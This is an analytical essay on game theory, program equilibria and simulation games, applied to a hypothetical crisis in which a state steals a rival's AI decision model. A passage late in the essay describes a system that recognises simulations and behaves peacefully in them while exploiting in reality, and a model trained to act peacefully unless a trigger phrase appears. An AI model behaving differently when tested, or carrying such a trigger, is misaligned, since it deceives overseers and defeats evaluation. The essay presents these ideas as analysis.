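According to Tennenholtz's *folk theorem*, the payoffs that program equilibria can produce in games generally are exactly those that are both feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can bring them about by some choice of actions, fixed or random. They are *individually rational* if each player gets at least what it could secure for itself whatever the other did.

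The proof extends the identical-program trick. The players pick any outcome that meets the two conditions and write a single program that assigns each of them a part in it. If one player submits anything else, the other's program does whatever hurts that player most. Since the agreed outcome is at least as good for each player as the punishment, neither gains by submitting a different program.

Peace satisfies the theorem's conditions, but so do many bad outcomes. The table applies the theorem to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three small games. For the three small games, it lists the simulator's payoff first, even though each side can read the other here.

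| Game | What each side can secure | Fair equilibrium | Another equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | First side always cooperates, second does so 60% of the time: 1.8, 3.4 |
| Stand-down game | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Second side exploits one withdrawal in ten: 12.5, 37.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | Each side stands firm seven times in ten: 2.02, 2.02 |
| Guessing game | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | None with different payoffs |

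Oesterheld gives the lopsided Prisoner's Dilemma example in the podcast. The side that always cooperates resents the arrangement, but if it submitted another program, its partner would defect every time and leave it with 1 instead of 1.8. With these payoffs, the first side would gain by switching programs only if its partner cooperated less than one time in three.

In Chicken, transparency can stabilise both good and bad outcomes. Without it, mutual yielding is unstable because either side could gain by standing firm. Programs can make it stable by yielding to an identical program and standing firm against any other. But they can also stabilise a much worse outcome. Suppose both sides submit a program that stands firm 70 percent of the time against an identical program and always against any other. They collide 49 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as in the ordinary mixed equilibrium,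 and each gets an average payoff of 2.02. Neither side gains by changing its program, because its opponent would then always stand firm, and the best it could do is yield and get 2.

Higher stakes don't remove the problem. If a collision is worth -97, programs of this kind can still sustain a collision rate of up to one in a hundred, compared with one in ten thousand in the ordinary mixed equilibrium. Two governments seem very unlikely to choose this on purpose, but they could get there by accident if each wrote stubbornness into its system and then found that neither could safely remove it alone.

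Transparency achieves nothing in the guessing game. One side's gain is the other's loss and neither has to accept less than zero, so the only possible payoff is zero for both. Oesterheld says in the podcast that firms with automated trading programs usually don't want competitors to see how the programs work, because trading is more or less this kind of contest.

Where the two sides do share some interests, the folk theorem implies that their dispute moves to an earlier stage, from who withdraws from the border to which pair of programs to submit. Each side prefers the pair that favours itself. Transparency can make a settlement hold once they reach it, but it does little to help them reach a good one.

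Experiments with learning programs have had mixed results. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one language model write programs against each other and revise them over ten rounds, and each copy could read its opponent's previous program. Copies told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. But the paper also cites an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error did not settle into cooperation.

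### How much transparency is enough?

Two rival states would rarely show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues studied the case where each program receives only a clue about the other. In their model, a program's input is a set of probabilities, such as a 70 percent chance that the opponent is DUPOC and a 30 percent chance that it always defects. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's program that the clue removes. The measure runs from zero, where the clue reveals nothing and the players are back in the ordinary game, to one, where it identifies the program exactly, as in Tennenholtz's setting.

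A program that receives only probabilities needs a rule for acting on them. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a level of *caution*. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if there is at least an 80 percent chance that it would cooperate with the opponent under full transparency.

The test used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim loses 1. Players chose among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, programs that always cooperate or always defect, and several that simulate the opponent. Even with full transparency, these eight programs produce some equilibria in which both sides always cooperate, one in which they cooperate some of the time, and others in which both defect.

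The researchers then raised transparency in steps of 0.01. More transparency generally supported more cooperation, but the change was abrupt. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, and a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In this version, the clue does not distinguish between programs that behave alike. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14, while programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

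Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the programs that earned more became more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation above the threshold, and none did below it. Competition among many programs that meet repeatedly, with the less successful ones dying out, can therefore select peace from the many equilibria the folk theorem allows. This mechanism might describe software agents in a market, but two nuclear powers meet in only a handful of serious crises, and neither can risk losing a few of them to find the right program.

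The exact thresholds also mean little outside the model, because the model assumes each side knows that its opponent is running one of eight short programs. They depend partly on an unsolved question in logic about how long it takes to prove that a search for a proof will fail. If the answer differs from the one the model assumes, high transparency still brings full cooperation in the model, but not in a single jump. It seems plausible that between states, as in the model, a small disclosure may achieve nothing until the two sides have made a larger one.

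One theorem in the same paper matters more for stolen models than any of the simulations. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always make its program do something different without changing what the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can do this, and neither picks its program at random, the outcomes of the program game are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so seeing part of a program supports cooperation only if the visible part changes when the behaviour does.

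If one side sees only how the other's program answers a set of test questions, the other side can change how the program behaves everywhere else without being noticed. A state that questions a rival's model through a commercial account has much the same limited view.

### What a stolen model leaves out

The blockade of the strait meets almost none of the conditions these theorems require. Only one side has the other's model. The blockaded state can't see what the blockading state's system would do, so it can't make its own restraint conditional on that system's behavior. When only one side can read the other, the game is different because one side in effect moves first and the other responds.

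Suppose the blockaded state retaliates by stealing its rival's model, so that each side holds the other's. This still isn't the game Tennenholtz studied, because the programs in his theorems take the opponent's code as input and cooperate or defect depending on what it contains. A naval staff's model takes intelligence reports as input. If the rival's model isn't among its inputs, its advice stays the same whatever that model is like. Each state then gains only an excellent forecast of the other, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a state that expects its rival to cooperate does better by defecting.

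A government could add the missing condition by announcing that its staff will run the rival's model before every decision and respond in kind. This would restrain the rival only if it knew about the policy and believed it. The rival would also have to know that its model had been copied, because a secret copy can inform the government that stole it but can't improve the rival's behaviour.

The program each side reads must also be the one that acts. Critch and colleagues state this assumption, writing that each institution has "full visibility into the other institution's true operating procedures". A thief usually gets less, because stolen weights come without the fielded model's instructions. The blockaded state could rewrite those instructions tomorrow, and the thief could not detect the deviation from the stolen copy. Even a model that a state handed over willingly might not be the one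 it uses.

Human control is also a problem for the identical-program design, which keeps the peace because its threat to defect is automatic. If an officer can overrule the program, the other side has to guess whether the officer would carry out the threat and honour the promise to cooperate. Keeping humans involved in military decisions may be wise for other reasons, but it means that neither side could read the other's final decision in its code, even if they shared all of it.

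## Who gains when only one side can simulate the other?

The blockading state can run a copy of its rival's model, but the rival can't simulate it. The extra information gives the blockading state an advantage in some games, while in others both sides gain or both lose. In Chicken, the state with the copy can lose because it can foresee its rival's move.

In the simplest case, one side has an accurate copy of the other's decision system, and each run of the copy reveals the choice the other side will actually make. The simulated side knows this when it designs its system. The outcome can change if the copy is secret or inaccurate, or if the system randomises.

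### Simulation as an extra move

Kovařík and colleagues turn an ordinary game into a *simulation game* by giving one player an extra action. That player can pay a cost, c, to learn what the other is about to do, and then play its best response. In the stand-down game, a simulator that pays will rely on a system that reciprocates and hedge against one that exploits. With c = 7, the game becomes:

| Simulator's choice | Simulated side reciprocates | Simulated side exploits |
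|---|---|---|
| Rely | 25, 25 | -100, 150 |
| Hedge | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then respond | 18, 25 | -7, 0 |

The simulated side knows that its rival can simulate it, but not whether it will. In most older models of commitment, the other player always sees the commitment. Here the simulator decides how often to simulate, and the benefit has to justify the effort.

The *value of information* measures what a look is worth. Let π(b) be the probability that the simulated side takes action b, and u(a, b) the simulator's payoff when it responds with a. Then:

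value of information = Σ_b π(b) · max_a u(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π(b) · u(a, b)

The first term is the simulator's average payoff if it sees each action before responding. The second is the highest average payoff it can get without seeing the action. Suppose the simulated side exploits with probability p, and p is at most one in five, so that relying blindly is still worthwhile. The simulator averages 25(1 − p) if it looks first and 25(1 − p) − 100p if it relies blindly. The difference is 100p, the loss of 100 that looking prevents multiplied by the probability of that loss.

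The simulator will always look if the information is worth more than c and never look if it is worth less. So a simulator that looks only some of the time must be indifferent, which means the information is worth exactly c.

### Buying trust in the stand-down game

With c = 7, the simulator is indifferent between simulating the other side and relying on it blindly when 100p = 7, so the simulated side exploits 7 percent of the time.

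The simulated side must also be indifferent between reciprocating and exploiting, or it would never mix the two. If it reciprocates, it gets 25 whether or not the simulator simulates it. If it exploits, it gets 150 when the simulator relies on it without simulating and 0 when the simulator simulates. Let s be the probability that the simulator simulates. Then 25 = 150(1 − s), so s = 5/6.

The simulated side's average payoff is therefore 25. A simulator that relies on the other side without simulating it averages 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25, and one that simulates first averages 0.93 × 25 − 7, which is also 16.25. Without simulation, both sides got 0. In about one of every 86 encounters, the simulator still relies without simulating and the other system exploits it.

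The same equations show what happens as the cost changes.

| Cost of simulating | Simulated side exploits | Simulator looks | Simulator's payoff | Simulated side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Over 20 | 20% or more | Never | 0 | 0 |

When simulation costs less, the simulated side cheats less often, but the simulator doesn't simulate more often. How often it simulates depends on how much the simulated side would gain by cheating. If the payoff for cheating rose from 150 to 1,000, the simulator would have to simulate 97.5 percent of the time. How often the simulated side cheats depends on the cost of simulation and on how much the simulator would lose from being cheated.

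Simulation probably costs close to nothing for a state that already has the copy. At RAND's estimate of the cost of running a model, five thousand 750-word answers would cost under $25. Analysts' time costs more, but very little compared with a war. Both sides' payoffs would then be close to 25, as if the simulated side could promise to reciprocate and prove it meant it.

But the old equilibrium without trust survives. If the simulated side is certain to exploit, the copy only confirms what the simulator already expects. So the simulator hedges without running the copy, and the simulated side gains nothing by becoming honest, because the simulator would not notice. With c = 7, this remains an equilibrium as long as the simulated side would exploit at least 72 percent of the time. Kovařík and colleagues proved that every equilibrium in which each side makes a fixed choice survives the introduction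 of simulation in the same way, unless someone pays the simulator to simulate. Two hostile states could therefore stay stuck at 0 even if one had a perfect copy of the other's decision system.

The good outcome extends well beyond this example. Kovařík and colleagues define a *generalised trust game* as one where both sides would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated side could visibly commit to the fixed action that serves it best. Their Theorem 5 shows that if simulation is cheap enough, such a game has an equilibrium with simulation that beats every ordinary equilibrium for both sides. (The theorem sets aside games where the simulator has several equally good responses and the other side cares which one it picks.)

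The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't a trust game in this sense, because a state that saw its rival's system cooperate would still defect. One-sided simulation therefore gives the rival no reason to build a cooperative system. Kovařík and colleagues also proved that determining whether simulation improves a game is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large game.

### Contests and secrets

In the guessing game, the copy is as valuable as it could be. The attacker gets 1 every time instead of averaging 0, minus whatever payoff it gives up to look, and the defender always gets -1.

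A large penalty for simulating doesn't protect the defender much. If simulating takes 0.9 points off the attacker's payoff, the attacker still does it every time, because a net gain of 0.1 is better than 0. The defender still loses a full point. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in every zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation never leaves the simulator worse off or the simulated side better off, whatever the penalty.

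Simulation can also hurt both sides when their cooperation depends on a secret. In an example from the same paper, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The first partner then protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the second partner guesses it correctly, they get 200, but a wrong guess sends them to prison, for a payoff of -999. With 456,976 possible passwords, the second partner wouldn't guess, so the two start the business. But if the second partner can cheaply simulate the first's choice of password, they will steal the money. The first partner would be left with -10 and so refuses to start the business, and both get 0.

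Missile submarines are a natural military version of the password game, since they deter only as long as the other side can't find them. Suppose two states could each gain 100 by scrapping their land-based missiles and relying on submarines. The first state's AI assigns its submarines to patrol areas chosen from a thousand, and the second state can run that AI. With the password game's payoffs, attacking a random area would bring the second state about -998 on average, so it wouldn't attack. But if running the AI to find the right area reduces its payoff by less than 100, it does better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The first state can foresee this and keeps its land-based missiles, so both states, including the one that can run the AI, miss out on the 100.

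This state would like to prove to its rival that it can't find the submarines. In some other games, both sides do best when simulation is possible but not free. Kovařík and colleagues construct one where a player decides whether to trust a partner, who can then choose a fair project protected by a password or a rigged guessing game. Without simulation, the partner would choose the rigged game, so the first player walks away. If simulation is free, the first player would steal the password, so the partner walks away. If simulation costs 101, it is worth buying to guard against the rigged game but not to steal the password, so both take part and get about 100 and 75. States would struggle to set such a price for a stolen model that costs a few dollars to run, though they might manage it with inspections they design together.

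### How the simulator loses at Chicken

In Chicken, the copy can help the side that doesn't have it. If the simulator always runs the copy before it acts, the simulated side's design works as a visible commitment. So the simulated side builds a system that stands firm and gets a payoff of 4, while the simulator yields and gets 2.

In the strait, the blockaded state could tune its naval staff's model to recommend firing on any ship that stops a tanker. The blockading admirals would run their copy of the model, predict a missile strike if they stopped a tanker, and let the tankers through. Without a copy, they might doubt that their rival would dare to fire, and the blockaded state might have the same doubt about them.

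The political scientist Steven Brams called this the "paradox of omniscience". In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), he imagined a person playing against a superior being that can foresee every choice. In Chicken, the person wins. In *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (2017), Brams and Kilgour count six games with this property among those where two players each have two actions and rank all four outcomes without ties. The person must know about the superior being's foresight, because someone who took it for an ordinary opponent might not dare to stand firm.

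The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a version with more than two choices. A human and a perfect predictor each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives its own number in dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human writes 9, knowing that the predictor will foresee it, and the predictor's best response is to write 1. One commenter adds that in a game of Chicken, a car with a rock on its accelerator would beat any intelligent driver.

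Brams suggested that the superior being's loss could be seen as a drawback of knowing the future, and that new rules could avoid it by letting the players make moves and countermoves after their first choices. *Game theory and omniscience* (Jordan, 2023) argues that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses only once. Both may be right about their own kind of game. A naval crisis usually lasts for days and leaves time to reconsider, so it is closer to Brams's kind, but a decision about whether to launch on warning might allow only one choice.

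### The advantage of moving first

Economists call the benefit of a visible commitment the *first-mover advantage*. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) gives the example of a player for whom Up gives a higher payoff than Down, whatever the other player does. Without commitment, the player chooses Up and gets 1. If it visibly commits to Down, the other player changes its response, and the first player gets 2. Simulation gives this advantage to the simulated side, because its choice is already fixed in its system when the other side simulates it.

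The guessing game shows that moving first isn't always an advantage. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) cites a theorem that the best commitment gives the first mover at least as high a payoff as any Nash equilibrium of the same game. But the theorem applies when the first mover can commit to odds and keep the result of the draw hidden. Exact-choice simulation reveals the result, so tossing a coin no longer protects the defender.

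Even in Chicken, the simulated side's advantage depends on the simulator actually running the simulation, and the simulated side can't be sure that it will. Suppose both sides expect the simulated side to yield. Checking would only reduce the simulator's payoff, so it stands firm without simulating. If the simulated side has secretly built a system that won't yield, the two collide. Any reduction in payoff from simulating, however small, is therefore enough to sustain the equilibrium in which the simulator wins 4 to 2.

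According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, this problem affects many standard games. If the second player must give up even a little payoff to see the first player's action, both players end up with the same payoffs as if the action were invisible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that slight errors in what the second player sees can have the same effect, although *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* showed that this depends on ruling out equilibria with randomisation. The stand-down game avoids this problem because the simulated side sometimes cheats, which gives the simulator a reason to keep looking. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found another exception. A type of contest where the second player chooses how closely to look has an equilibrium with randomisation that preserves the full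 value of commitment.

If simulation uses no resources, the outcome depends on whether either side might make a mistake. A simulator that is certain its rival will yield can still choose not to simulate it. But if the rival's system might stand firm by accident, simulating it could prevent a collision and has no downside, so the simulator always does it. Kovařík and colleagues show that this leaves only the outcome that favours the simulated side. The same is true if the simulator is rewarded simply for simulating.

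Governments probably behave more like this than like a simulator that weighs the expense of every run. An intelligence service that has obtained a rival's model will want to justify the expense, and no admiral would want to explain after a collision why nobody ran the model. *The Fragility of Commitment* similarly finds that commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational.

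Choosing not to simulate doesn't always protect the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game with a single equilibrium, which gives the simulator 2 and the other side 1. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium with those payoffs reversed, even though simulating is optional. To avoid that outcome, the simulator would have to convince the other side that it won't simulate. That would be hard for a state known by its rival to have a copy of the rival's decision system.

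The simulator's loss may still be good for peace. When the simulator runs the simulation and yields, the two sides never collide, whereas in the ordinary mixed equilibrium they collide one time in four. Their combined payoff rises from 5 to 6, although the simulator's own payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.

### If the simulator can make threats

These results assume that the simulator always plays its best response to what it sees, so it never carries out a threat that would leave it worse off. Kovařík and colleagues made this assumption to simplify a first analysis and acknowledge that it limits how widely their results apply. The limit is severe in nuclear strategy, where a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by retaliating, yet deterrence depends on its rival believing that it would.

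The assumption matters little in the stand-down game, since hedging against a system that exploits is in the simulator's own interest, and it doesn't matter at all in the guessing game. In Chicken, it determines who wins. If the simulator could bind itself to stand firm whatever the copy did, the simulated side would get 1 from a stubborn system and 2 from a yielding one. It would build a yielding system, and the simulator would get 4. But the simulator wouldn't need a copy for this, only a commitment that its rival could see before finishing its system. If each side commits to standing firm before learning that the other has, they collide.

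The simulator might also gain by bluffing, because the simulated side has to design its system around what it believes the simulator wants. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* studies second movers that exploit this dependence by behaving as if they had different preferences, and finds that the first mover often has almost no way to detect it. A blockading state could get its rival's engineers to build a more cautious model by convincing them that it would rather fight than back down. It could then run its copy of the model to check whether the bluff had worked.

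A state can also make a threat without committing to carry out the worst of it. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models states fighting a conventional war over something they both want, which could accidentally escalate to a nuclear exchange. A simulator that predicts its rival won't back down could respond with a limited clash instead of yielding, accepting some risk of nuclear war without having to choose it. The copy might predict what the rival's staff would recommend after the first shots, but it couldn't predict a collision in fog or a captain mishearing an order.

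### If the system can tell that it is being run

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that an AI agent can't distinguish a sufficiently good simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues warn that such simulations may become harder to build as AI agents grow more capable and the situations more complicated.

In the stand-down game, a little detection is enough to destroy trust. Suppose the simulated side's system sometimes recognises a simulation, reciprocates in it, and then exploits the simulator in reality. If the system recognises one simulation in ten, the simulator has to look 93 percent of the time instead of 83 percent to keep the simulated side honest. If it recognises more than one in six, even constant looking fails, because a system that exploits would then average more than 150 × 1/6 = 25, the payoff for an honest system. The two states then return to the equilibrium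 without trust.

The system wouldn't have to be clever to do this. Its owner could train it to look for a phrase that appears only in genuine intelligence reports and to behave peacefully when the phrase is missing. A thief who had the weights but had never seen a genuine report would see only the peaceful behaviour.

In the guessing game, the defender would benefit most from such a trick, because it could show the attacker one site and guard the other. In Chicken, the simulated side does better if its rival can be sure that the copy matches the real system. Showing a stubborn system while keeping a cautious one for real crises would protect the simulated side from a collision if the simulator stood firm anyway. But a simulator that suspected this would stop believing the copy, and the simulated side would lose its first-mover advantage.

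### Which game is a real crisis?

The standard example of nuclear Chicken is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had placed missiles in Cuba, and the United States had to choose between a naval blockade and an air strike. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." When the crisis is read as a game of Chicken, each side most wanted the other to back down, and war was the worst outcome for both.

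Brams and Kilgour think this misstates what the Americans wanted. They propose the rankings below, from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, with the United States listed first.

| American choice | Soviets withdraw missiles | Soviets keep missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Air strike | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

In this version, the Americans prefer to blockade if the missiles are being removed and to bomb if they are staying. As evidence, Brams and Kilgour cite President Kennedy's offer to lift the blockade and promise not to invade if the missiles were removed, and his brother Robert's statement that "if they did not remove those bases, we would remove them".

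The difference greatly affects the value of a copy. If the rankings are treated as payoffs, the game's only equilibrium without simulation is mixed, and both sides average 2.5. If the Americans can simulate the Soviets, a Soviet system that keeps the missiles would meet an air strike and get 1, while one that withdraws them would meet a blockade and get 3. The Soviets would therefore withdraw, and both sides would get 3, before subtracting whatever simulation takes from the American payoff. If it takes less than 0.75, the old equilibrium disappears, so the two sides can't get stuck in it as they can in the stand-down game.

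Brams and Kilgour point out that in lopsided games like this one, it matters who does the predicting. If the Soviets had held the copy instead, they would have kept their missiles if the American system chose the blockade, leaving the Americans with 1. They would have withdrawn the missiles if it chose the air strike, giving the Americans 2. The Americans would therefore have built a system that chose the air strike, and both sides would have ended up with 2 instead of 2.5, whereas a copy in Washington would have helped both.

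The evidence for these rankings is not very strong. A government playing Chicken would also say it was going to remove the bases, because a player who admits it might swerve loses. Brams and Kilgour mention that the Soviets had four times as many troops in Cuba as American intelligence believed, along with tactical nuclear weapons that they would have used against an invasion. If Kennedy's advisers had known this, they might have ranked an air strike well below first. Still, the Americans would probably have preferred a peaceful withdrawal to bombing missiles that were already being packed up, and that preference alone would rule out Chicken.

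Scholars disagree about how to classify nuclear crises. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, sort them into four models by how much each side would gain from using nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control escalation. They argue that different models fit different crises. Green and Long (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, agree that there are different kinds of crises but classify them differently. If experts can't settle this decades later with access to the documents, a state in the middle of a crisis can hardly be sure which kind it faces, or whether it should want its rival to have a copy of its decision system.

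Crises over territory or prestige are a lot like the game of Chicken, especially when neither side would gain from striking first but events could get out of hand. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his son that Kennedy would "make a fuss, make more of a fuss, and then agree" to the missiles. He formed this impression after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion and a summit where Kennedy felt he had looked weak. Expecting Kennedy to back down encouraged Khrushchev to press ahead.

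The stand-down game is a better fit for arms control and for the end of a crisis, when both sides want to pull back but each fears that the other will take advantage. Brams and Kilgour model the dispute between Israel and Iran over Iran's nuclear programme with a game of nearly this form. In their game, one player always does better by breaking faith, but it may cooperate if the other can predict its choice accurately. Iran said it wanted enriched uranium only for civilian energy, while Israel suspected a weapon. If Iran was telling the truth, a reliable forecast of its choices would have helped both governments.

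Few crises as a whole resemble the guessing game, because no nuclear power thinks that every loss for its rival is a gain for itself. But parts of a crisis do, such as hunting for submarines or choosing which bases to defend. These parts matter most when striking first looks attractive, since a state that can find all its rival's weapons has less to fear from retaliation.

A single crisis can contain all three games. In the strait, the two navies are playing Chicken over the tankers, will have to play something like the stand-down game to go home, and are guessing where the other has put its submarines. If one model advises a state on all three, the state can't let its rival check that its intentions are peaceful without also revealing where its submarines patrol. It would have to use a separate system for each game and guard the submarine system much more closely.

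## Would knowing a rival's red lines prevent war?

Each side has only two choices in the three small games, but real disputes usually allow many settlements. The two states in the strait could let half the tankers through, for example, or charge them a toll. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states ever fight when fighting destroys part of what they want to divide. One of his answers is that neither side knows what the other would accept, which a copy of a rival's decision system might show.

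### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100 or fight for it. Fighting costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and war would cost them c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize. Both then prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. This is the *bargaining range*.

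The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling on war and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they can nearly always divide it, because they can add money or other issues to the deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it.

So a state that goes to war has missed a better deal, and Fearon finds two convincing reasons why it might. One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A government knows how much it would sacrifice over a dispute, but it gains by exaggerating. If it can say anything without consequence, it will give whichever answer brings the smallest demand, so the other side learns nothing by asking. On 18 July 1914 Germany's secretary of state wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's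 ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia.

A government can make a warning believable by mobilising troops or staking its reputation on it. But a signal is informative only if a less determined state would be afraid to send it, and such signals often carry a real risk of war. A copy of the rival's decision system could provide the same information without that risk, because the simulating state would not have to trust its rival's warnings.

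The other reason for war is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. A copy of the rival's decision system helps much less with this problem.

### What the simulator gains and who pays for it

Suppose control of the strait is worth 100 and each state would win a war half the time. War would do the simulator 10 worth of harm, so fighting is worth 40 to it. The simulated side would suffer 10 worth of harm if it is tough and 40 if it is cautious, so a tough state accepts any offer of 40 or more and a cautious one accepts 10 or more. The simulator makes a single offer, and the other side accepts it or fights.

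Let h be the probability that the rival is cautious rather than tough. If the simulator offers 40, both types accept and it keeps 60. If it offers 10, a cautious rival accepts and the simulator keeps 90, but a tough rival fights and the simulator gets 40. The lower offer yields an average of 90h + 40(1 − h) = 40 + 50h, so the simulator does better by risking war when h is above 40 percent.

A side with an accurate copy of its rival's decision system would offer 10 to a cautious rival and 40 to a tough one. It would never fight, and its average payoff would be 60 + 30h, where h is the probability that the rival is cautious.

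| Chance that the rival is cautious | Risk of war without a copy | Simulator's average, without and with a copy | Cautious rival's share, without and with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 60, 69 | 40, 10 |
| 50% | 50% | 65, 75 | 10, 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 80, 84 | 10, 10 |

A tough rival gets 40 in every case, either from a settlement or from a war.

At 50 percent, the copy removes a one-in-two risk of war and leaves nobody worse off. The simulator gains 10, which is what the two sides would have lost on average by fighting. At 30 percent, there is no risk of war to remove, because the simulator already makes the generous offer to be safe. The copy ends the simulator's doubt, which cuts a cautious rival's share from 40 to 10.

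With a third type of rival, a copy can both prevent war and worsen the terms for the simulated side. Suppose the simulated side's losses from war are equally likely to be 10, 25 or 40. Without a copy, the simulator does best by offering 25, which leads to war one time in three. With a copy, the risk of war falls to zero, but the most cautious type, which would lose 40 in a war, gets 10 instead of 25. A government that cares about the terms would therefore have good reason to object to being simulated, even if the copy made war less likely.

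Here the simulator gets everything the two sides save by not fighting, because it makes the only offer. If they could bargain, the simulated side would probably keep some of those savings.

### When the simulated side hardens its red lines

All this assumes that the simulated side's red lines stay fixed. A cautious state that knew about the copy could build a system that recommends war over anything less than 40. The simulator would see this and offer 40. The state could go further and build a system that demands almost 60, because fighting is worth only 40 to the simulator. As in the game of Chicken, the state gets a larger share by visibly committing not to back down.

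The two states still avoid war in this version, as long as the simulating state believes its rival will follow its decision system. But if it expects the rival's officers to overrule the system and settle for 10, it will offer 10. If the officers then follow the system, they will reject an offer that a cautious government would have accepted, and the two states will fight.

Hardening is most dangerous when the other side has no copy of the system. If a state without a copy thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cautious, it offers 10, which only a cautious rival accepts, and has to fight half the time. But if a cautious rival wrongly suspects that its system has been copied and hardens it, the first state can't see the change and still offers 10. The hardened system refuses and war is certain, so a false rumour that a model was stolen could do more harm than a real theft.

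### Where knowing the red lines isn't enough

Two states can know everything about each other and still fight, because one can't trust the other to keep a bargain later. Fearon explains preventive war this way. Suppose the strait brings in 100 a year, both states value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, and the winner of a war keeps the strait for good. Permanent control is then worth 1,000. One state has a 50 percent chance of winning now but only a 30 percent chance from next year on, and war would cost it 100.

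If the declining state fights now, it gets 0.5 × 1,000 − 100 = 400 on average. If it waits, war will be worth only 200 to it, so its stronger rival can give it only 20 a year. Even if the rival gave up all of this year's income, peace would be worth only 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280. The declining state therefore attacks. The rival would be willing to promise better terms, but would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. A copy of today's system wouldn't help, because both sides already know what the rival will want next year.

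The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes of war to a race to build artificial superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems contribute more to the risk of a pre-emptive war than private information does. That seems right if the winner of the race would gain a large and lasting military advantage.

Bargaining information alone doesn't give a state a reason to attack before its rival obtains the copy. In the strait example, the copy lets the rival push a cautious state down to 10, but the state would also get 10 by fighting, so it gains nothing by attacking first. However, the copy may also show the rival how to win a war, and that could give the state a reason to attack early.

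Suppose the simulation shows that the rival's staff would take six hours to recommend sending the fleet to sea, and that attacking within those hours would raise the simulating side's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. If war costs each side 10 percent of the value in dispute, the simulating side can expect 65 percent from attacking first and won't settle for less. The rival can expect 40 percent from attacking first, so it won't concede more than 60 percent, and no settlement satisfies both sides. In Fearon's model, this happens whenever the advantage of striking first is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the advantage is 25 percentage points and the combined costs are 20.

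Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. European leaders believed in these advantages in July 1914, but their countries had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems worse. A stolen copy of a rival's decision system may fit this argument less well, because it can create an advantage overnight that disappears when the rival changes the system. But if a nuclear war would destroy more than everything in dispute is worth, better odds alone can't make a first strike worthwhile.

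The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how knowledge of a rival can make war more attractive. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan's much better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region and helped it plan an effective offensive. Japan couldn't convince Russia that its confidence was misplaced, because Russia would not have believed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have revealed the plan.

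A copy of Japan's decision system would have shown the Tsar that Japan was prepared to fight, which might have persuaded him to compromise. But it might also have shown him where Japan would attack, and then he could have reinforced his defences and conceded nothing. Japan would then have had a stronger reason to attack before the reinforcements arrived.

### Spying on a suspected bomb builder

In Fearon's model, states learn from each other's actions and statements. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds spying. One state secretly decides whether to build a nuclear bomb. Its enemy would like to destroy a bomb but would regret attacking an empty site. The first state can prove it has no bomb by admitting inspectors, but this would damage it politically, and the enemy doesn't know how much. The enemy's intelligence service reports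 "bomb" or "no bomb", and both states know how often it is right.

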